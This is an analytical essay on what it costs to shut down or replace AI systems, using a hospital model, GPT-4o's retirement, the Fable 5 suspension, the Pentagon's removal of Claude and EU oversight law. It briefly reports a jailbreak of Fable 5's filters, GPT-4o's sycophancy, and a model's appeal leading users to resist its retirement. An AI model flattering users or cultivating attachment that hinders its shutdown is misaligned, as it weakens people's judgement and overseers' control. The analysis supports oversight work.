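Dependence usually takes years to develop, which gives people time to notice and change course. It may also develop more slowly than these writers feared, since the colonoscopy studies don't clearly show that experienced people lose their skills. But a gradual change is easy to ignore. If the hospital's stopping cost starts at zero and rises by £3,000 a year, the value of the switch falls each year by only about £300 per update, which hardly anyone would notice if the system kept getting more useful. The switch becomes worthless after 20 years with perfect checking, or after only nine with the poor checking in the table.

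The hospital could find out how dependent it has become by scheduling operations by hand for a day every few months and recording the delays. A one-day test would underestimate the disruption from a long shutdown, because staff can postpone other work for a day but not for a month. Repeated tests would still show whether the disruption was increasing.

A fallback lowers the stopping cost, and some laws require one. Suppose the hospital keeps the previous version of its scheduling system ready, so that C falls from 30 to 10. With the same poor checking, the hospital can now act on its staff's alarms instead of ignoring them, and the switch is worth £1,600 per update. The fallback is worth having if maintaining it costs less than that. It also helps when better checking is impossible, for example because nobody on the staff knows how the new version sets its priorities.

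Fallbacks can fail together with the system they replace. An older version may contain the same fault, or a second supplier may use the same underlying model. A supplier that could take on one hospital at short notice may be unable to take on fifty on the same day. Staff who would take over need practice. Sourbut recommends planning in advance how to limit the harm of a shutdown, since it may be too late once a dangerous system has to stop.

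A switch can also be useful without anyone pressing it, if the supplier fears losing the customer. Suppose careful testing costs the supplier £2,000 per update and reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to 1%. The hospital notices half of the faults and leaves the supplier whenever it finds one. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of losing the hospital by 4.5 percentage points. If the contract is worth £100,000 to the supplier, that is an expected loss of £4,500, which is more than the £2,000 the supplier saves by not testing.

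With tested updates, the hospital gains an average of £9,300 from each one instead of £3,000, even if it never stops the system. This £6,300 increase is larger than the £6,000 increase from a perfect, free switch, though the supplier may pass on the cost of testing. The table above leaves out this benefit because its figures are based on a fixed 10% chance of a fault. The benefit may be the best reason to keep a switch that looks worthless in those figures.

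The hospital's threat to leave works only if the supplier believes it, and the hospital's dependence on the supplier makes it harder to believe. If stopping costs the hospital £80,000 and a fault costs £60,000, the supplier can safely assume that the hospital will stay. Suppliers also have a reason to raise the cost of leaving, for instance by storing schedules in a format that no other system can read. The hospital could make its threat more credible by signing a contract that ends automatically after a serious fault. It would have to arrange a fallback first, because without one it might need to ask for an exception itself.

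## Two chatbot models withdrawn from the public: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

Sourbut thought affection for an AI could make people as unwilling to unplug it as economic need could. OpenAI met this kind of resistance in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and some users mourned it like a friend. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. Both companies had other models ready to replace them.

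### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and most users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Users began posting petitions and protests within hours, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within a day, and paying customers got GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

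OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

People who chose GPT-4o after its return did not always get it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional. A user who noticed a colder tone might have to guess whether the model had changed.

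On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had a better personality, gave more help with creative work and let users adjust their warmth. It also said that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use.

If ChatGPT had 400 million users on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people. The 0.1% may also be a share of all users, including those on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. In that case, if one user in twenty paid, about 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o were still using it.

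OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models remain available through its API, which developers use to build models into their own programs. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the later version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February, leaving one from November 2024 as the most recent. So even users who could write their own programs couldn't get back quite the same model.

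### What users said they had lost

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the week after the first removal. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, 27% described an emotional bond, and 6% described both. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Another had a companion named Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

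The business owner's loss is like a hospital's when it has to replace its scheduling system. She has to learn how the new model responds and rewrite her instructions, but a good enough replacement would eventually make up for this. For the user who misses Rui, even a more capable model may not be a replacement.

Many people also objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the other posts. That is a small sample, and someone who complains of being forced is already close to complaining about rights.

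Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sort them by content. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Another 28% said that nothing else was an adequate substitute. (A post could count under two reasons.)

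Only 2.3% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted whether it could be replaced. But people who had found another model they liked had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

Neither study can show how many of GPT-4o's users felt this way. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each. Both studies left out users who moved to GPT-5 without complaint and those who were upset but never posted about it.

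### Why some people wanted GPT-4o withdrawn

GPT-4o's warmth also worried people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model too flattering and agreeable, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's safety improvements over GPT-4o. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that they hoped it would die soon.

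Users can't easily check for sycophancy. Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into a café, and the model praises her plan. The praise may look the same whether the plan is good or bad. She could describe the plan as a stranger's and ask what is wrong with it, but she will think to do this only if she already suspects flattery.

*Fortune*'s Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the revolt before the final retirement partly to the newer model's colder personality. Part of what users missed may therefore have been the quality that OpenAI was trying to reduce. A model can be kind without being sycophantic, for instance by gently telling the woman that her café is likely to fail, but a user used to praise may still find this cold.

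*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it, because people get attached to the models that please them most and then defend them. If this happened with GPT-4o, the protests are good evidence that losing it hurt, but weak evidence that keeping it was good for the protesters. It would still be wrong to dismiss all the protests, because the business owner had an ordinary commercial reason to object and people often have good reasons for valuing emotional support.

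When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it cited low use and better replacements. It did not mention sycophancy or emotional reliance, though these concerns may have influenced the decision.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public and had automatic filters to block dangerous requests.

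Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way to get around the filters. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said they had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that "Dario refused" (The Next Web, 2026). An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, but The Decoder says the 90 minutes began with the written order, shortly after 5 p.m.

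The order came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. Willison (2026) recorded the last reply at 9:57 p.m. Washington time, less than five hours after the written order. The next attempt, a minute later, returned an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

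### The disputed security reason

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

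Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute who said on 9 June that his team had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It was unclear whether this had influenced the order.

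*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that Anthropic can't call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that a jailbreak of it offers nothing special. But the two claims are compatible, because the model could be very dangerous even if this jailbreak unlocked only abilities that other models already had. It is harder to determine whether someone could have extended the jailbreak to the dangerous abilities, and customers had no way of judging that.

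Some observers thought the government wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and it passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government more early access to future models so that officials could test them before release.

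### What the suspension disrupted

Fable 5's users could go back to Opus 4.8, which many had probably been using the week before. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a similar statement by Carns that British hospitals had been "piloting" the model. Neither statement names a hospital or describes any harm to patients. A hospital that is only trying out a model normally still has its previous way of working, which it would not lose in three days.

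Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls because the controls took tools away from people who defend computer systems. Their concern is plausible, since they used the model for tasks it did better than its substitutes. But in their letter they warned of a risk and did not document an attack that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have prevented.

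The suspension may matter most as a warning to organisations that depend on such models for longer. Mishcon de Reya advised firms to work out what would happen to their critical processes if a model disappeared at 48 hours' notice or less. It also noted that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend a service to comply with regulations, so customers may have no claim to compensation.

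### Comparing the withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, so there are three withdrawals to compare.

| | GPT-4o, first removal | GPT-4o, retirement | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Time since release | 451 days | 641 days | 3 days |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | US government |
| Notice to users | None or almost none | 15 days | A few hours at most |
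| Main substitute | GPT-5, released that day | GPT-5.2, already widely used | Opus 4.8, already in use |
| Return | Within days, for paying users | None in ChatGPT | On 1 July |

Length of use may explain why people grieved for GPT-4o but mostly argued about policy when Fable 5 disappeared. In 451 days, a person can build habits, a shared history with a model and a way of working that relies on it, which is hardly possible in three days. However, people who used GPT-4o for longer may also have liked it more from the start, and the two models had different uses. Much of the discussion of Fable 5 concerned programming and security, while many of GPT-4o's defenders wanted a companion.

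Attachment could also explain the difference even if length of use mattered little. Some people may have grown fond of GPT-4o within a week because of its manner. Some of Fable 5's users had presumably talked to earlier Claude models for years. If they were attached to Claude in general, they could continue with Opus 4.8 and might not feel they had lost anyone.

The substitutes differed in how familiar they were to users, which benchmarks don't measure. GPT-5 was OpenAI's most advanced model, but it was new to GPT-4o's users and many disliked its tone. Fable 5's users already knew Opus 4.8, though it was less capable than Fable 5. For someone with established habits, a familiar older model may be a better fallback than a stronger new one. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users that kind of fallback when it restored the model.

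Comparing these two models can't show which explanation is right, because they differed in all three respects. They also differed in who decided to withdraw them and in whether users could expect them back; Anthropic said from the first day that it was trying to restore access to Fable 5. Even the difference in grief is uncertain, because Lai and Wu studied posts under a hashtag that attracted GPT-4o's most devoted users, while the reports on Fable 5 mostly quote politicians, lawyers and security experts.

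The two withdrawals of GPT-4o are easier to compare, and they suggest that strong protest is not enough to bring a model back. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not restore the model. Most users had already stopped using it, so OpenAI had fewer customers to lose. Those who remained were probably the most attached, and their loss may have been greater than the average user's loss in August. In the stopping-cost model, the cost can therefore fall for the company that decides while rising for some of the people affected.

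OpenAI could learn more from its own records. For example, it could compare how many people returned to GPT-4o among those who had used it for one month by August 2025 and those who had used it for a year. Both groups lost the same model on the same day and got the same substitute. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who dislike a model tend to stop using it within a year.

### Studies of attachment and dependence

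*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* (Kim, 2026) describes two studies of how people become attached to AI. From a survey of 301 US adults, Kim concluded that people first used AI for practical purposes and then came to feel close to it. The other study followed 234 university students in Singapore. Habitual use predicted growing attachment, and attachment grew faster in students who saw the AI as more human.

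The American survey can't establish that order because it was cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time. If frequent users feel closer to an AI, use may have created the closeness, or closeness may have led to more use. The Singaporean study is better evidence because it shows which came first. But loneliness could still cause both. A student who is lonely after moving to a new city might start using a chatbot more in September and feel attached by December. Neither study took the AI away, so neither can show how people would have coped without it.

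Kim argues that safety also depends on people's ability to keep a system off after stopping it, and calls this *reactivation resistance*. OpenAI showed little of it in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it. That may have been a reasonable correction of a hasty decision, but it would be more worrying if a company gave in as quickly after withdrawing a model it knew to be dangerous.

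*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of disempowerment, used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds was found in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

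Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence. Some users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, or became distressed about message limits, which are in effect short shutdowns. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user seemed to have no one else to rely on. A sudden withdrawal could hurt these users most.

Conversations with more attachment or dependence also had more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had happened. In separate data from over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. People seem able to notice some kinds of harm but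 not others, so a model's popularity is a poor check on whether it is good for its users.

The percentages are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a person called mild and Claude called moderate counted as close agreement. The study also looked at single conversations with Claude rather than following people over months, and GPT-4o's users may differ from Claude's.

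Its results are also correlations, so a provider can't determine from them whether to withdraw a model. If dependent users turn out to be more isolated than others, the chatbot may have drawn them away from their friends, and they may recover some of those friendships once it is gone. But the data could look the same if they turned to the chatbot because they had no friends, and withdrawing it would then take away the only support they have.

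When a provider is already planning to retire a model, it could get better evidence of how the loss affects people by choosing at random which users lose access in the first month and which in the third. In between, it could ask both groups, with their consent, how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. The answers would include people who never post about losing the model. The provider would need to offer extra help to anyone who seemed at risk, and a few months might be too short for some benefits to appear.

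## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude

Users lost access to Fable 5 only three days after its public release. The US military, by contrast, had been using Claude for well over a year when President Trump ordered it to stop on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. Removing Claude took about seven months, even though rival companies were eager to replace it.

### How Claude reached classified networks

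According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that, until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

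Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on these networks. Its Maven system, which helps armed forces analyse intelligence and select targets, also used Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to weapons.

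Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't see what people typed or change the model. A new version had to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before anyone could use it. Only the military could shut Claude down, and Anthropic could limit how the military used it only through the terms of the contract.

### The dispute over two uses

Those terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

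Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not individual operations.

O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that the Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict the lawful use of a critical tool or insert itself into the chain of command. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, Anthropic would have controlled a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense,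 in the middle of some operations, which is a serious objection if soldiers have only minutes to act. But the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the two limits.

The limit on autonomous weapons was a requirement for human oversight. Both sides could agree that people should make lethal decisions and still disagree about whether a supplier's contract should guarantee this or whether it should be left to the law and the military's own rules.

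### The order to stop

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the limits or declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and a few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

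The Pentagon thus planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, in wartime, even though it officially considered the supplier a security risk. This would suggest a very high stopping cost if officials believed the risk was real, but the District Court concluded that they did not really fear sabotage and wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were "very close". If the court is right, the officials saw little danger in waiting, and the six-month period is much weaker evidence of a high stopping cost.

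Some civilian agencies stopped much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An organisation can cut off access this quickly when it doesn't wait for a replacement, but stopping may still have disrupted these agencies' work. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the order, so it probably didn't know what it would lose.

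### Two court cases

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In California, a judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation. In the other case, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on 8 April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk.

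On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges stressed that Claude was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that can't be a reason to replace Claude with another language model, because the others are black boxes too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

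The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future version of Claude. This worry has some basis, because tests can show how a model answers thousands of typical requests but can't easily rule out behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the same is true of every other supplier's models, and the judge in California found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own.

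Neither case could force the Pentagon to keep Claude, since even the California judge said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The rulings mattered more to other agencies and to contractors, whom Hegseth had told to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

The government also made exceptions. According to news reports cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos around April. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was still divided over Anthropic in September.

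### What the Pentagon had to replace

Switching models was only a small part of the work. The table shows what people expected in March 2026, according to Scientific American, a Reuters report in Air Force Times, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

| Task | Expected time | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a different model | Minutes | Scientific American; an unnamed source close to Palantir called it "simple" |
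| Starting to replace the tools in use in the Iran war | More than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Bloomberg Government) |
| Recertifying systems for military use | Months | An unnamed contractor (Air Force Times) |
| Recertifying when a new system replaces an old one | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security (Air Force Times) |
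| Rebuilding parts of Maven | No estimate | An unnamed source (Air Force Times) |
| Retraining people | Much longer than installing the model | Scientific American |

Recertification is slow because any software on a classified network has to pass strict security reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Engineers can rebuild software while officials review the new model, but the switch will take at least as long as the slowest task.

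Maven needed rebuilding because it contained prompts and workflows that people had made with Claude Code. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. An organisation that switches models may have to redo work that hundreds of people have built on the old one.

What people had learned about Claude's weaknesses also became less useful. Kahn worried that automation bias would increase slightly at first, because people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. A doctor who knows that a system confuses two diseases has the same problem when her hospital changes systems. Replacing an AI can therefore make human oversight worse for a while, even if the new AI is just as accurate.

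### Users who delayed

Some people who relied on Claude tried to keep it. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. If that is true, dependence on Claude was still growing after the order to remove it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay replacing Claude, because they expected the government and Anthropic to reach a deal before the deadline. Both people were anonymous, and a few such accounts can't show how common this was.

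Other staff complied because they feared for their careers. An unnamed official said that some people had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. This was slow, but it shows that the Pentagon still had a fallback. Claude had been on classified networks for little more than a year, so many of its users must have known how to do the work without it, but fewer would know how after ten years of using it.

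The order to remove Claude was not prompted by a malfunction. Users who thought it was the best tool available had no reason of their own to give it up, and might have cooperated more readily if it had started reporting enemy positions that did not exist. The case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to replace an AI that works, but weak evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a dangerous one. Staff would first have to recognise the danger. In an emergency, they could also cut off access at once, as the civilian agencies did, and accept worse tools until a replacement was ready.

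### Whether use ended

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". The original order's 180-day deadline had passed about a week earlier, so the Pentagon had either missed it or moved it. In early October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026).

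Maven's switch took much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted for recertification. One reason may be that he was describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas Maven kept much of its existing software. The Pentagon could also prioritize approving new models, and OpenAI had signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of Trump's order. People who depend on a tool may generally be too pessimistic about losing it, since they know what they will lose but not how well they will adapt.

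Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, an unnamed contractor had said that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. They may both have been right, since the replacements had half a year to improve, but Michael also had a strong incentive to present his own policy as a success. Neither Michael nor the contractor gave any measurement of accuracy, which matters more than speed in deciding whether a building is a barracks.

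Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government's restrictions, such as not being able to build agents or connect the AI to email, so government systems would probably have been slow even with Claude.

### A dependence that leaders examined late

In September, Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", even without the dispute. For example, a supplier could fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with an inferior tool. He now wanted the military to have several models so that it could switch when one overtook another.

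The Pentagon seems to have looked closely at this dependence only after deciding to end it. According to the District Court, the department's record identifies no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, although Claude had been in use since 2024. The Pentagon did not order contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic until the phase-out. If it had asked a year earlier, it could have certified a second model before it needed one.

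An earlier incident had given officials a reason to ask. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use. In a memo, Michael listed the incident among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic and warned that the company might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, but it could have refused to supply new versions, and the old one would gradually have become outdated.

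O'Brien and Toropin report that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The company had an interest in reassuring the Pentagon, but it did have other suppliers from the first day, while the Pentagon first had to get another model approved for its classified networks.

Having several suppliers protects an organisation against losing one of them, but it helps less if the whole organisation comes to depend on language models in general. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but a rule like this also gives them less practice at working without AI.

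### A thousand targets in a day

Claude remained in use during the first weeks of the Iran war. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would mean finishing one every 86 seconds on average, though each review could take longer if several people shared the work.

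| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target, one review each | Time per target, two separate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

These figures assume that reviewers work around the clock and do nothing else, so keeping ten on duty would take 30 people working eight-hour shifts. In 14 minutes, a trained analyst might be able to compare a target's coordinates with a map and look at a recent image, but probably couldn't investigate who uses the building. A team of 50 could do much more, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets properly.

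The military may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Ten analysts working eight hours a day for 30 days could spend 2.4 hours on each of 1,000 targets. But even a careful review can go out of date, for example if a military building becomes a school. Someone then has to check the target again shortly before the strike, and a fast campaign leaves less time for that.

Even good reviewers miss some mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. They would stop eight mistaken strikes and let two through, and an air strike can't be undone the way a programmer's bad edit often can.

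### The school in Minab

One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to *Newsweek*. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

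Nobody has publicly established what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but it also contains other software, and the military may have chosen the target without using Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know whether Claude had been involved. That is plausible, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude. For the same reason, the company can't investigate the strike without the Pentagon's help.

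Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but we can't tell from this how much that person knew or how long they had. Each of the reported causes would need a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who compared Maven's proposal with the same old records would have found no discrepancy, however careful she was. She would have needed a recent image or a source outside the system. If commanders ignored warnings, someone had already noticed the danger, and more checking would not have helped unless that person could stop the strike. Making people more sceptical of the AI would be the main remedy only if they had trusted it too much.

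Removing Claude would not by itself have fixed any of these problems, because Maven stayed in use with other models. A different model using the same outdated records could propose the same school as a target.

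## Laws that require oversight and a means of shutdown

The European Union's AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do with civilian systems that it classes as *high-risk*. A system can be high-risk because people use it in a sensitive area, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A hospital's diagnostic system would often qualify, but the tenant's insurance assistant probably would not. The Act exempts people who use AI privately, so the tenant would have no duties under it anyway. It also exempts purely military systems, so it would not apply to software like Maven.

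The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

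First, they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. This ability corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. For the diagnostic system, it might include knowing that the system is less accurate for children. But none of the five abilities explicitly concerns the options a system leaves out. A recruiter may understand a hiring system's limitations and still not know who was among the 490 applicants it didn't shortlist.

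Second, overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may be prone to automation bias. Third, they must be able to interpret the output correctly. For example, a score of 80 might mean that an image looks more suspicious than 80% of others. A doctor who reads it as an 80% chance of cancer may order the wrong treatment, even if the score is accurate.

Fourth, they must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In principle they can always disregard an output, but they may not be able to reverse it. The recruiter can still invite an applicant whom the system rejected yesterday, but a nurse can't take back a drug that a pump has already delivered.

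Fifth, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". A factory robot may be safe standing still, but an insulin pump that stops could harm the patient, so its safe state might be a low, fixed dose and an alarm. The clause concerns the system's condition and does not require the deployer to have another way of doing the work. A hospital's scheduling system that saves its lists and shuts down properly has reached a safe state, but the hospital may still have to cancel operations.

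Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get through. The second check helps much less if the same blurry photograph misleads both people.

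### Competent overseers and postponed deadlines

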